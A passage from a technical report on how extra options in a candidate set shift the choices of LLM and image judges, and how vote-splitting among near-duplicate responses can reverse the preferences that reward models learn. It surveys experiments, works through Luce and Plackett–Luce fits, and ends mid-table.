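where ΔL is the measured change in the log-odds, n₃ the difference between two runs of the three-label set, and n₂ the difference between two runs of the pair.

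Suppose the true shift is s, and the noise in the two measurements has variances σ₃² and σ₂². The square of the measured shift then averages s² + σ₃² + σ₂². The difference between two runs of one set contains that set's noise twice, so its square averages 2σ₃² or 2σ₂². Half the sum of these squares therefore averages σ₃² + σ₂², the noise variance in ΔL, and subtracting it leaves s² on average. For example, with a true shift of 0.20 and a noise standard deviation of 0.16, the uncorrected figure would be about 0.26. The researchers controlled for position by averaging over orders with A before B and orders with B before A.

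| Added label | Typical size of the shift | Average shift toward A, C last | Average shift toward A, C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| from an unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| random, from the same topic | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| similar to A | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| similar to B | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| paraphrase of B | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

The figures are for the bank and assistant messages and are in nats, the unit of natural log-odds. The typical size is a root mean square, which ignores direction. If A and B start with even odds, a shift of 0.20 moves A's chance against B from 50 to 55 per cent, and a shift of 0.52 moves it to 63 per cent. The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17. Even an unrelated label, which received no more than 0.1 per cent of the probability, changed the odds between the other two by more than the noise.

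Such changes rarely altered the final answer. Across all the bank messages, not just the close ones, adding an unrelated, random or similar label changed Jev's top label in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent when the same call was repeated. Adding a paraphrase of B changed it in 15 per cent, but this includes cases where the paraphrase itself became the top label.

A label similar to B took probability from B and so helped A, which is a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have helped B, so the data rule it out for these labels. But the similarity effect appeared on only one side, because a label similar to A did not hurt A and even helped it a little when listed first. These results also don't show that Jev is immune to decoys. A decoy is a worse version of another option, such as a more expensive beer of the same quality, and a label that resembles B is not necessarily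 a worse version of B. Rajput and colleagues list experiments with such decoys as future work.

Adding a paraphrase of B tests what Luce's formula and elimination by aspects predict about copies. On average, A's probability fell only from 65.6 to 64.0 per cent, where elimination by aspects predicts no change and Luce's formula predicts a fall to about 49. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the combined share for it and B, while elimination by aspects predicts half for an exact copy. A's log-odds against B rose by 0.37, about half of the 0.69 that elimination by aspects predicts.

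Rajput and colleagues therefore reject both predictions. The result is still compatible with elimination by aspects if the two wordings share most but not all of what Jev responds to. For example, if A has a weight of 656, the shared meaning 296, B's own wording 48 and the paraphrase's own wording 25, then adding the paraphrase lowers A's share from 65.6 per cent to 64.0, as measured, and the paraphrase gets 12.3, against a measured 12.4. This fit doesn't support the theory, because with that many free weights the theory can fit a wide range of averages. But it shows that treating a paraphrase as an exact copy makes the test stricter than the theory is.

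The shifts grew as the list got longer. With unrelated labels added, the typical shift was 0.26 for a list of four, 0.39 for eight, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. With labels from the same topic, the shift was somewhat smaller, reaching 0.80 at 255. Preference data usually has sets of four to nine responses, which are at the low end of this scale. Long lists of unrelated labels also pushed the odds toward the wrong answer and cut accuracy from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent.

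Rajput and colleagues put up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions into the same call, and the average probability of A changed by less than 0.001, so longer input alone does not explain the effect. Only options that answer the same question seem to influence the probability, which suggests that Jev processes the list as a whole before scoring any one label.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each label removed nearly all of the dependence on the list, leaving shifts below 0.02. But choosing the label with the highest probability of "yes" was right 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from a list. With 128 labels, it was right 69.3 per cent of the time, against 84.9 per cent for choosing from a list. Seeing the alternatives together helps the model choose the best one, but also makes its probabilities depend on the list. A developer who replaces n-wise ranking with pointwise rating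 may face a similar loss of accuracy, though its size could be quite different for long responses.

Tests of two small models give a rough idea of how much the scoring method matters. Kev-4B scores each option independently, and adding a label moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base received all the labels in one prompt, which is closer to a listwise prompt, and its odds moved by 0.70 to 1.10. However, Qwen3.5-4B-Base chose correctly between A and B on only 55 per cent of the close calls, against 73 per cent for Jev, so its instability may be due as much to its weakness as to the prompt.

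### Removing an exam answer

Ranking model responses involves longer options and more than one decision. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) took a first step by using answers to exam questions. They had five models rank the four answers to each of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They then removed one answer, had the models rank the other three, and compared how the models had ordered those three each time.

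Zhao and colleagues scored the comparison from 0 to 100, with 100 for identical orders. When they removed a wrong answer, the models scored between 65 (Llama-3-70B) and 81 (GPT-4o). When they removed the right answer, Llama-3-70B scored 50 and GPT-4o scored 66. They conclude that irrelevant alternatives easily sway the models' preferences.

These scores are hard to interpret. The formula is 1 − d/2n, where n is the number of answers and d is the smallest number of edits that turns one order into the other. If an edit inserts or deletes one answer, then of the six possible orders of three answers, one is 0 edits from the original, four are 2 edits away and the exact reverse is 4 edits away. A random order is therefore 2 edits away on average, which gives an average score of 1 − 2/6, or 67 out of 100. Other readings of the formula put chance even higher. All five models scored below 67 after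 the right answer was removed, which is worse than random ranking, so the scores probably reflect something besides reordering, such as new letters for the remaining answers or invalid rankings. They don't show how often two answers changed places.

This experiment has other problems as a test of choice-set effects. Removing an answer moves the ones below it up a place, and these models were very sensitive to position. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the preferred answer changed for between 17 per cent of pairs (Qwen-1.5-110B) and 33 per cent (GPT-4o). The researchers also did not repeat the rankings with nothing changed. Once the right answer is removed, the three that remain are all wrong, so there is little reason to prefer one to another. Some reordering among them would not mean that the model is a poor judge of answers that differ in quality.

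Zhao and colleagues also tested how language models build a ranking. The Plackett–Luce model and its contextual extension both assume that a judge works from best to worst. When asked for the worst answer first, the language models gave the same complete order as when asked for the best first in only 28 to 45 per cent of questions. That is far above the roughly 4 per cent expected from two random rankings of four answers, but a developer who switches the direction of a ranking prompt should still expect many labels to change, even with the same candidate set.

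### Swapping one response for another

Tripathi and colleagues ran the test on actual model responses that most closely matches the definition of a choice-set effect. In an appendix to their study of feedback protocols, they took prompts from UltraFeedback, each with four responses, and had two Llama 3 models rank {A, B, C} and then {A, B, D}. They counted how often the order of A and B reversed. The swapped response was last of the three in one version and first in the other. In a separate appendix, they tested the same models for cycles.

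| Judge | A and B reverse, changed response last | A and B reverse, changed response first | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1% | 13.5% | 7.6% |

The caption for the reversal results uses the term "intransitivity", which refers to cycles, but the column headings and the text describe the swap. All the figures were slightly lower for judgments of instruction-following alone, with reversals between 6.0 and 14.6 per cent.

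The design avoids changes in position, since A and B stay in the same places and D takes C's place. But A always comes before B, so a judge with a strong bias toward earlier responses would rank A first in both sets and show no reversal. Position bias could therefore hide choice-set effects here. Testing both orders of A and B would show whether it does.

The main weakness is the lack of a noise floor, a measure of how often a judge's rankings disagree when the responses stay the same. Suppose a judge picks its usual favourite between A and B 96.3 per cent of the time, whatever the third response is. Two independent rankings would then disagree 7.1 per cent of the time, the lower of the two figures for the 70B model. If the judge picked its usual favourite 90.6 per cent of the time, they would disagree 17.0 per cent of the time, the highest figure in the table. So fairly slight instability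 could account for all the reversals.

The rates of cycles make this more of a concern. They come from pairwise comparisons, yet they are almost the same as the rates of reversal with the changed response last. The two measures count different things, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that these judges contradicted themselves about as often with no third response to influence them.

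Noise of a constant size would not explain why reversals were about 6.5 points more frequent when the changed response came first. One possible reason is that these models process text in order, so a third response placed first can affect how they process everything after it, while one placed after A and B can affect only the final ranking. Nobody has tested this explanation, and any change at the start of a prompt may disturb the output more than a later one. Jev's shifts were also larger when a similar label or a paraphrase came first, so varying the order is advisable even if the reason is unclear.

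Tripathi and colleagues did not check whether C and D were worse than A and B. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of very different ability, so the swap may replace a bad response with an excellent one. The reversals could include attraction effects, similarity effects and legitimate corrections, where another response revealed an error in A. The figures do not distinguish among them.

### Judges that change their minds anyway

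*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) shows how much order alone can affect the verdicts of text judges. Four models compared pairs of summaries of the same 50 articles, in both orders. The study repeated the whole procedure three times with identical prompts, which provides a baseline for random variation that Tripathi and colleagues lacked.

| Judge | Preference reverses with the order, no ties allowed | Preference reverses with the order, ties allowed |
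|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45–47% | 39–43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42–46% | 31–37% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 21–26% | 18–21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31–33% | 32–33% |

The ranges cover the three repetitions. GPT-4o-mini reversed its preference in almost half of the pairs when the two summaries swapped places. A judge that picked at random would reverse its preference in half of the pairs, and one that considered only position would reverse it in all of them. If a researcher added a third summary and changed the positions of the other two, the position effect could hide any choice-set effect. The rate for GPT-OSS-120b also varied by more than 5 percentage points between identical repetitions, so a difference of that size between two candidate sets would be weak evidence of a choice-set effect in a sample of 300 pairs.

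Allowing ties did not always make judges more consistent. GPT-5-mini had fewer reversals, but it often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. With those cases included, its verdicts differed between the two orders in 57 to 59 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 to 46 per cent when ties were not allowed. Reporting only reversals therefore gives a lower figure for a judge that uses ties, even if its judgments depend on the order just as much.

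Recent pairwise measures of judge consistency capture some of these problems but not choice-set effects, because they never show the judge more than two responses at once. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes one measure for contradictions between a judge's choices when a pair is shown in each order, and another that compares all of a judge's pairwise preferences with the possible rankings, including rankings with ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines measures for cycles and for conflicts between a judge's scores and its pairwise choices. It also counts as a cycle any case where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C equal, so cycle rates are comparable only between studies that treat ties the same way.

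Comparing a judge's performance across the sets that happen to occur is a risky substitute for experiments, because the questions differ in difficulty as well as in their mix of answers. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) analysed 67,163 sets of answers to 15,336 reasoning questions and measured how often a judge ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Judges did much better on questions that the answering model usually answered correctly. The presence of more correct answers in those sets can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern persisted among sets with the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Questions that produce few correct answers are also harder to judge. Swapping one response for another on the same question keeps the difficulty constant.

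The experiments differ a lot in how well they isolate the effect of the added option.

| Study | Options | Allowance for noise | Position | Is the added option worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itzhak and colleagues | products with a price and a rating | significance tests, no repeats | all orders | yes on paper, but one model sometimes preferred it |
| Valkanova and Yordanov | job candidates with two qualifications | 600 answers per choice from GPT-4; exact probabilities from GPT-3.5 | all orders | yes, by construction |
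| Rajput and colleagues | short labels | repeated runs of every set | balanced orders | a wrong label, but not designed as a decoy |
| Zhao and colleagues | exam answers | none | changes when an answer goes | not always, since some removed answers were right |
| Tripathi and colleagues | model responses | none | A and B fixed, swap in one place | not checked |

The best-controlled tests use the simplest options, and the one test that uses ordinary model responses does not account for noise. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* uses both a noise floor and decoys that the judge itself rates as worse. It mainly tests images, but it also found an effect above the noise floor with text decoys for one of its judges.

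A fairer noise floor for the test by Tripathi and colleagues would come from replacing C with a reworded C that makes the same points equally well. Repeating the same prompt would put the floor close to zero if the model always returns its most likely answer, because the rankings should be almost identical. Replacing C with D changes hundreds of words, and some judgments may flip after any change of that size. If A and B reversed in 6 per cent of cases after the rewording and in 7.1 per cent after the swap to D, only about one point would be due to what D says. If they reversed in only 1 per cent after the rewording, most of the reversals after the swap would be choice-set effects.

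## What reward models learn from choices among more than two responses

A reward model can learn the wrong preference even from judges whose preferences never change. This can happen when the judges see three or more responses and name only their favourite, and a developer then fits Luce's formula to their choices. Xu and colleagues used the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline" to show how near-duplicates split a vote, and traced the effects on the reward model and on the language model that trains on its scores.

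### How a majority preference gets reversed

Suppose responses come in two types, and 60 per cent of people prefer type 1 while 40 per cent prefer type 2. Xu and colleagues suggest political commentary as an example, where conservatives and liberals each want their own side's view. People have no preference between responses of the same type. A developer asks these people to choose among two type 1 responses, A and A′, and one type 2 response, B. Those who prefer type 1 split evenly between A and A′, so A and A′ each get 30 per cent of the choices and B gets 40 per cent.

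To train a reward model on favourites, the developer minimises the average of

$$-\ln \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(y')}},$$

where y is the response that a judge chose from the set S, and r is the reward. For sets of two, this is the same as InstructGPT's pairwise loss. With enough data, the fitted probabilities match the observed shares, so the reward for B exceeds the reward for A by ln(0.4/0.3) = ln(4/3), or about 0.29. The reward model gives the higher score to the type that most people like less. If the same people had chosen between A and B alone, 60 per cent would have picked A, and A's reward would have been higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

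Suppose judges prefer A to B by three to two when they compare only those two, and then a third response is added that is nearly the same as A. Luce's formula predicts that B will get 25 per cent of the choices from the set of three. B gets 40 per cent, because A's supporters split their choices between two responses while B's supporters still all choose B. The formula can't represent this split, so fitting it to the data raises B's reward instead.

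As with the dog lovers and cat lovers, nobody has changed their mind. The error occurs because the population is divided, some options are near-duplicates, and the formula accounts for neither.

In practice, developers sample the responses from a language model, so the mix of types varies from set to set. Let ζ be the probability that a sampled response is of type 1, and n the number of responses in a set. In sets that contain both types, a response of type 1 wins 60 per cent of the time, because that is how many people like type 1. If the two types had equal rewards, Luce's formula would predict that type 1 wins in proportion to its share of the responses. The fit therefore gives type 1 the lower reward whenever the share of people who like it is smaller than its average share of the responses in mixed sets. Xu and colleagues show that this threshold is

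$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}.$$

For pairs, the threshold is always one half, so the majority's type gets the higher reward. For three responses, the numerator is ζ(1 − ζ)(1 + ζ) and the denominator is 3ζ(1 − ζ), so the threshold is (1 + ζ)/3.

| Share of type 1 among sampled responses (ζ) | 2 responses | 3 responses | 4 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
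| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

With ζ at 0.80, a 65 per cent majority for type 1 would be enough in sets of three but not in sets of four. The threshold also rises with ζ, so the data become more misleading as the language model gets better at producing what most people want. If the first round of training succeeds and the developer samples the next sets from the improved model, the second round is more likely to move the model in the wrong direction.

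Xu and colleagues prove that below the threshold, with unlimited data, the trained language model almost always generates type 2. The same is true of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model. They also ran simulations in which 60 per cent of people liked type 1 and ζ was 0.80. The language model learned to generate type 1 when trained on pairs, but type 2 when trained on larger sets. By their formula, sets of three lie exactly on the boundary for these values, so clear failure should begin with sets of four.

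The outcome is so extreme partly because, in their setup, the penalty for drifting from the starting model matters less as the data grow. With a fixed penalty, the damage depends on how strong the penalty is. For example, if a language model starts at 20 per cent type 2 and the reward gap is ln(4/3), training raises type 2 to only 25 per cent with a penalty weight of 1, but to 82 per cent with a weight of 0.1.

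Some training methods fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning trains the language model directly, so that its odds of generating one response rather than another match how often people prefer it. If people prefer type 1 responses to type 2 responses in 60 per cent of comparisons, and there are 10 possible responses of each type, the model generates a type 1 response 60 per cent of the time, as intended. If there are instead 100 possible type 2 responses, each type 1 response is still 1.5 times as likely as each type 2 response, but type 1's total share falls to 15/115, or 13 per cent. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are many more ways to word a thousand-word idea than a ten-word one. They prove that sequence likelihood calibration, a related method, fails in the same way.

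### An experiment with one question

Xu and colleagues also tested the reversal on real text, using a single prompt that asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, and GPT-4 tended to add some background. GPT-4 also served as the annotator. The researchers told it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more in 70 per cent of cases, and as someone who wanted a concise answer in the rest.

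The researchers trained two reward models, both starting from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. One was trained on 800 pairs of answers, each with one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and the other on 800 sets of four, each with one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They tested both models on 1,000 new pairs.

The reward model trained on pairs predicted the annotator's choice about 70 per cent of the time, roughly as often as if it had always favoured GPT-4's answer. The model trained on sets of four was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. Yet the simulated annotator picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time in both training sets, so its preference between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers had hardly changed. This supports vote-splitting as the explanation.

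In the sets of four, GPT-4's three answers each get about 23 per cent of the choices and GPT-3.5's one answer gets 30 per cent, so the fitted reward favours GPT-3.5 by about 0.25. If each set had included only two answers from GPT-4, each would have got 35 per cent, and the reward model should have learned the right order. The reversal therefore depends on the number of near-duplicates in each set, which the researchers chose.

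Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, though they say others led to similar results. They also created the two groups of annotators themselves by writing two instructions. Real annotators usually care about differences between two informative answers, and the more they care, the less evenly they split their choices. The experiment shows that a standard reward model can make this error on ordinary text, but not how often the error occurs in data from human annotators.

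### Favourites, pairs and full rankings

InstructGPT's contractors ranked every response they were shown, which gives more information than picking a favourite. Xu and colleagues don't work out what would happen if the people in their example ranked all three responses, so the figures for rankings here were calculated for this report.

The 60 per cent who like type 1 rank A and A′ in the top two, in either order, and B last. The other 40 per cent rank B first, followed by A and A′ in either order. If a developer splits these rankings into pairs, A and A′ each beat B 60 per cent of the time, and beat each other equally often. The Bradley–Terry model fits all three results exactly, with a reward for type 1 that is ln 1.5 higher than B's. Separate pairwise comparisons would have given the same answer.

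A Plackett–Luce fit to the whole rankings also puts type 1 first, but it exaggerates the difference. Let B have a strength of 1, and A and A′ a strength of w each. The fit chooses w to maximise

$$\left(\frac{w}{2w+1}\cdot\frac{w}{w+1}\right)^{0.6}\left(\frac{1}{2w+1}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\right)^{0.4}.$$

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 0.8w² − w − 1.2 = 0, so w = 2, and type 1 leads by ln 2, or about 0.69.

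| What people report | How the developer fits it | Reward of A minus reward of B | Implied chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourite of three | Luce's formula | −0.29 | 43% |
| favourite of three | Bradley–Terry, after splitting into winner–loser pairs | −0.29 | 43% |
| full ranking | Bradley–Terry, after splitting into all pairs | +0.41 | 60% |
| full ranking | Plackett–Luce | +0.69 | 67% |

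The Plackett–Luce fit predicts that B comes first 20 per cent of the time, when it actually comes first 40 per cent of the time. The fit underestimates B because A′ always comes second when A comes first, which raises the strength it gives type 1. Near-duplicates therefore help their type when people rank the responses, but hurt it when people name only a favourite. With these three responses, the fit would favour type 1 if more than 4/9 of people liked it, so 45 per cent would be enough.

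Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion doesn't help when judges pick only their favourite. If the winner counts as beating each of the others, A beats B in 30 per cent of the sets and B beats A in 40 per cent, so the error of ln(4/3) remains. The missing information is how the 30 per cent who picked A′ would rank A against B.

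*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that fitting whole rankings and fitting their pairs both converge on the true reward if judges follow the Plackett–Luce model and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under those assumptions, fitting whole rankings needs less data. In a divided population with near-duplicate responses, however, the two methods converge on different rewards, and in this example only splitting rankings into pairs recovers the share of people who prefer A. InstructGPT's method, which splits rankings into pairs, is therefore somewhat less statistically efficient but also less vulnerable to this kind of population.

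*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) argues that converting choices among several responses into pairs loses information, and trains language models directly on the best response or the top few from a set. One version uses Luce's formula, so a divided population could mislead it in the way Xu and colleagues describe. Another version, based on rankings instead of strengths, produced strong results.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let judges reject all the responses in a set. The reward for a response is the log-odds that a judge chooses it over rejecting the whole set, and a positive reward means the response is acceptable. Their model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they call a tolerable approximation in their setting but not for tasks where the alternatives are correlated.

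Near-duplicates could distort rewards here as well. Suppose 70 per cent of judges find an answer acceptable and 30 per cent would reject it. If the answer is shown alone, it gets a reward of ln(0.7/0.3), or about +0.85. If the set contains three equivalent versions, each gets about 23 per cent of the choices and a reward of about −0.25. All three then count as unacceptable, although 70 per cent of judges would accept any of them.

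### What InstructGPT's training does with the pairs

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when trained on shuffled pairs because pairs from the same ranking share responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them, so the model could update on the same response eight separate times in one pass through the data.

Keeping each ranking together avoids this. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once. The program uses those scores to compute the loss for all 36 pairs, then updates the model once using the average loss. This takes much less computation than running the model separately for every pair. Averaging also keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting more than a prompt with four. The developers reported much better accuracy on comparisons kept out of training.

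Grouping the pairs prevents the reward model from overfitting to repeated texts, but it doesn't change any of the labels. If a contractor ranked A above B only because a decoy made A look good, the pair is still labeled as a win for A. Splitting works in the example with two types because each person ranks A and B in the same order whatever else is in the set, but it can't correct an order that the set has changed.

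When no set of fixed rewards can reproduce the preferences observed in pairwise comparisons, a reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry learns the rewards whose predictions come closest on average, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Pairs that judges compared more often count for more in this average.

Suppose again that a judge prefers A to B 80 per cent of the time when C is present and 60 per cent of the time when D is. If half the sets contain C and half contain D, A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with B. Ignoring pairs that involve C or D, the reward model then scores A about 0.85 higher than B. If nine-tenths of the sets contain C, A wins 78 per cent and the difference rises to 1.27. The difference changes even though the judge and the two responses are the same, because the reward model learns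 an average over the sets that the developer happened to show.

A larger dataset makes that average more precise, but the average still depends on the choice sets. If a developer stores only the pairs, as in the published version of HPDv2, nobody can check whether A's lead depended on C.

### Near-duplicates across a dataset

When judges compare only two responses at a time, a third can't affect their judgment, but the reward model still depends on which responses are in the dataset. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method of fitting a reward model can give a substantially different result when a developer adds a near-duplicate of one response and collects comparisons between it and all the others. This can happen even with enough data to measure every pairwise preference accurately.

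When judges compare every pair equally often, the standard reward-model fit ranks responses by their average win rate, as the Borda count does. Adding a near-duplicate of one response can therefore change the order of the others. Each of them gets another opponent of the same kind, which helps those that do well against that kind.

Suppose three descriptions of Paris focus on romance, art and food. Romance beats art in 60 per cent of comparisons and food in 55 per cent, and art beats food in 70 per cent. Romance has the highest average win rate, at 57.5 per cent, followed by art at 55. If a developer adds a copy of the food description, art wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with romance and 70 per cent with each food description, so its average rises to 60 per cent, while romance's falls to 56.7. Art now gets the highest reward, although romance still beats every other description head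 to head. These numbers can arise even when every judge has a fixed ranking.

Procaccia and colleagues found a similar reversal in a case study with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest average score, but one trained after the researchers added near-duplicates gave art the highest.

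Procaccia and colleagues propose giving near-duplicates less weight. Their method represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. A near-duplicate mostly takes weight from the response it resembles, so the total weight of that kind of response hardly changes. In the example, if romance and art have a weight of one-third each and the two food descriptions have one-sixth each, romance ranks first again. The researchers prove that their method is robust to near-duplicates, and in the case study it gave almost the same scores with and without them.

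Both the proof and the method depend on assumptions that preference data may not meet. The proof requires enough comparisons between every pair of responses, but a newly generated response often appears in only one comparison, so Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first. They also assume that people value similar texts similarly. A response with one wrong date could be very similar to the correct version but much worse, so the method might treat a decoy as a harmless copy. They don't claim to know how common near-duplicates are, and they note that a language model might not normally produce such distinct categories for this prompt.

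Adding an option can reverse the result even when it isn't a copy of an existing one. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard training on two options led the language model to choose the one the majority preferred almost every time. When the data also included a third option, the model chose the other of the original two almost every time. The paper proposes using a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which always selects an option that beats every other head to head if one exists. In the simulation, this rule chose the majority's option with or without the third.

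### What pairs cannot reveal

Comparing responses in pairs protects a reward model from vote-splitting but loses information that larger sets can reveal. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study the correlated probit model, in which people's values for different responses follow a joint normal distribution. If two responses are positively correlated, people who like one more than average also tend to like the other more than average. The researchers prove that for any such distribution over three or more responses, infinitely many others give exactly the same result in every pair.

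When all the responses are equally popular on average, each one beats each of the others half the time, however their values are correlated. Pairwise choices therefore can't show whether B′ is a copy of B or an unrelated response of equal appeal. Choices from A, B and B′ together can, because an exact copy takes its share only from B, while an unrelated response also takes from A. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that favourites from sets of three are enough to determine all the averages and correlations in their model, up to changes that can't affect any choice.

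In their tests, models were given a person's ranking of four items and then predicted which of two others that person would prefer. With simulated people for whom all items were equally popular but strongly correlated, Luce's formula and the correlated model trained on pairs each did no better than chance, at 50 per cent correct. The correlated model trained on choices from three was correct 79 per cent of the time.

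The benefits were smaller on real data. On one set of sushi preferences, the correlated model trained on choices among three items was right 68 per cent of the time, against 66 for Luce's formula and 65 for the correlated model trained on pairs. For jokes and films, it did about as well as Luce's formula. The correlations did change which items were worth offering together. Under Luce's formula, the best menu of two was fatty tuna and tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. Under the correlated model, it was sea urchin and one kind of tuna, which gave more people a favourite.

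None of these tests used model responses, which would be harder to study this way. The number of judgments needed grows at least with the square of the number of responses, and most prompts in preference data get only one or a few rankings. So developers would have to estimate correlations between general features of responses instead of between individual texts. The theoretical guarantee also requires far more judgments when some order of three responses is rare. Halving the probability of the rarest order multiplies the required number by at least 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The required number is an upper bound, though, and the method may need far fewer judgments in practice.

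Pairwise comparisons can also fail to reveal groups of people with opposite tastes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes a population where half the people value certain features and the other half dislike them equally strongly. If each person compares one pair, the two responses in every pair are chosen equally often, just as they would be if nobody cared about those features. Having each person choose one of three responses is enough to distinguish these cases, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the responses vary enough.

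For example, suppose half the population strongly prefers short answers and half strongly prefers long ones. If they choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, the shares might be 44, 12 and 44 per cent. A population with no preference about length would give each answer a third, so the medium answer's low share shows that the population is divided.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated people who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Their method sorts people into groups and trains a language model for each group. With choices among three responses instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0 to 58.4 for the other. It fell slightly for the third, from 65.1 to 63.4. The gains were modest, and a version given each person's true group reached 71 to 77 per cent.

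Pairwise choices can also reveal such groups. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied pairwise choices by one person can reveal that person's preferences, although the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors ranked responses to thousands of prompts, so recording who made each judgment could provide some of the same information. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) finds that anonymous pairwise choices can't separate lasting disagreement between people from answers, such as "no preference", that a forced choice hides. Asking the same annotator again and allowing them to abstain can separate the two.

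The case for sets of three also depends on each person's values staying the same when the set changes. If judges are drawn to the middle option, the medium answer gets more than 12 per cent of the choices and the population looks less divided than it is. Decoys can be more misleading. If a decoy D is a worse version of A but takes most of its share from B, a correlated model would tend to treat D as similar to B rather than A.

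## One experiment from an AI judge's candidate set to a trained image model

Vote-splitting can mislead a reward model even when no judge's preferences change. To find out how a change in a judge's preferences affects training, an experiment has to follow one judge from its candidate sets to the model that learns from its verdicts. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Yu Chang and colleagues, November 2026) does this for images. AI models that can read both text and pictures judge images generated from a text prompt, and an image generator learns from their verdicts.

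### Fifty worse images and fifty copies of one

Chang and colleagues took 400 prompts from the test split of HPDv2, using 300 for development and holding back 100 for a final check. The basic candidate set for each prompt was the three images that people had ranked highest, called A, B and C. In a listwise prompt, the researchers showed the judge these three images and one added image, and asked it to pick the best. The added image's position varied between prompts but stayed the same within each one.

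The added image had to be one the judge considered worse than A and B. It was either an image that people had ranked below C for the same prompt or one they had ranked last for another prompt. The judge rated each candidate alone, usually on a 10-point scale, and the added image had to score at least one point below both A and B. It also had to lose to each of them in pairwise comparisons, in both orders. Chang and colleagues ran these comparisons on a random sample of the images and on every image that changed the winner, and discarded any that failed. An image that the judge considers worse than both A and B should not give it a good reason to reconsider them, though a strong fourth image might. If the added image makes the judge switch from A to B, the judge violates condition alpha.

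Each set received up to fifty such images, one at a time, and counted as sensitive if the winner was not the same for all of them. If a judge departed from its usual answer at random 1 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of sets tested with fifty images would count as sensitive through chance alone. To measure the noise floor over the same number of trials, Chang and colleagues made fifty near-identical copies of one worse image, with tiny changes in position, brightness and compression, and counted how often the winner varied among those.

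| Judge | Winner varies across fifty worse images | Winner varies across fifty copies | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

On the 100 held-out prompts, the difference for Qwen3-VL-32B was 20.0 points. The added image almost never won, so nearly all the changes were between A, B and C, and most were close calls. When the three original images were those that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth, the difference for the same judge fell to 8.8 points. Huber, Payne and Puto expect the same pattern in people.

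### What a single image does

These rates depend on trying fifty images. Adding just one worse image to A, B and C changed Qwen3-VL-8B's winner in 26.8 per cent of sets, adding one of the copies changed it in 26.2 per cent, and adding a plain grey square changed it in 22.4 per cent. The first two figures should be about equal, because a copy of a worse image is also a worse image. The grey square result shows that most of the change comes from adding any fourth picture, which alters the wording of the prompt and usually moves some of the other images down a place.

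The test with fifty images avoids this problem because the number of images and their positions never change. Its records also show the effect of fewer tries. The figures below, for Qwen3-VL-8B, show how often at least one added image produced a winner other than the set's most frequent winner.

| Added images tried | Worse images | Copies of one | Difference, in points |
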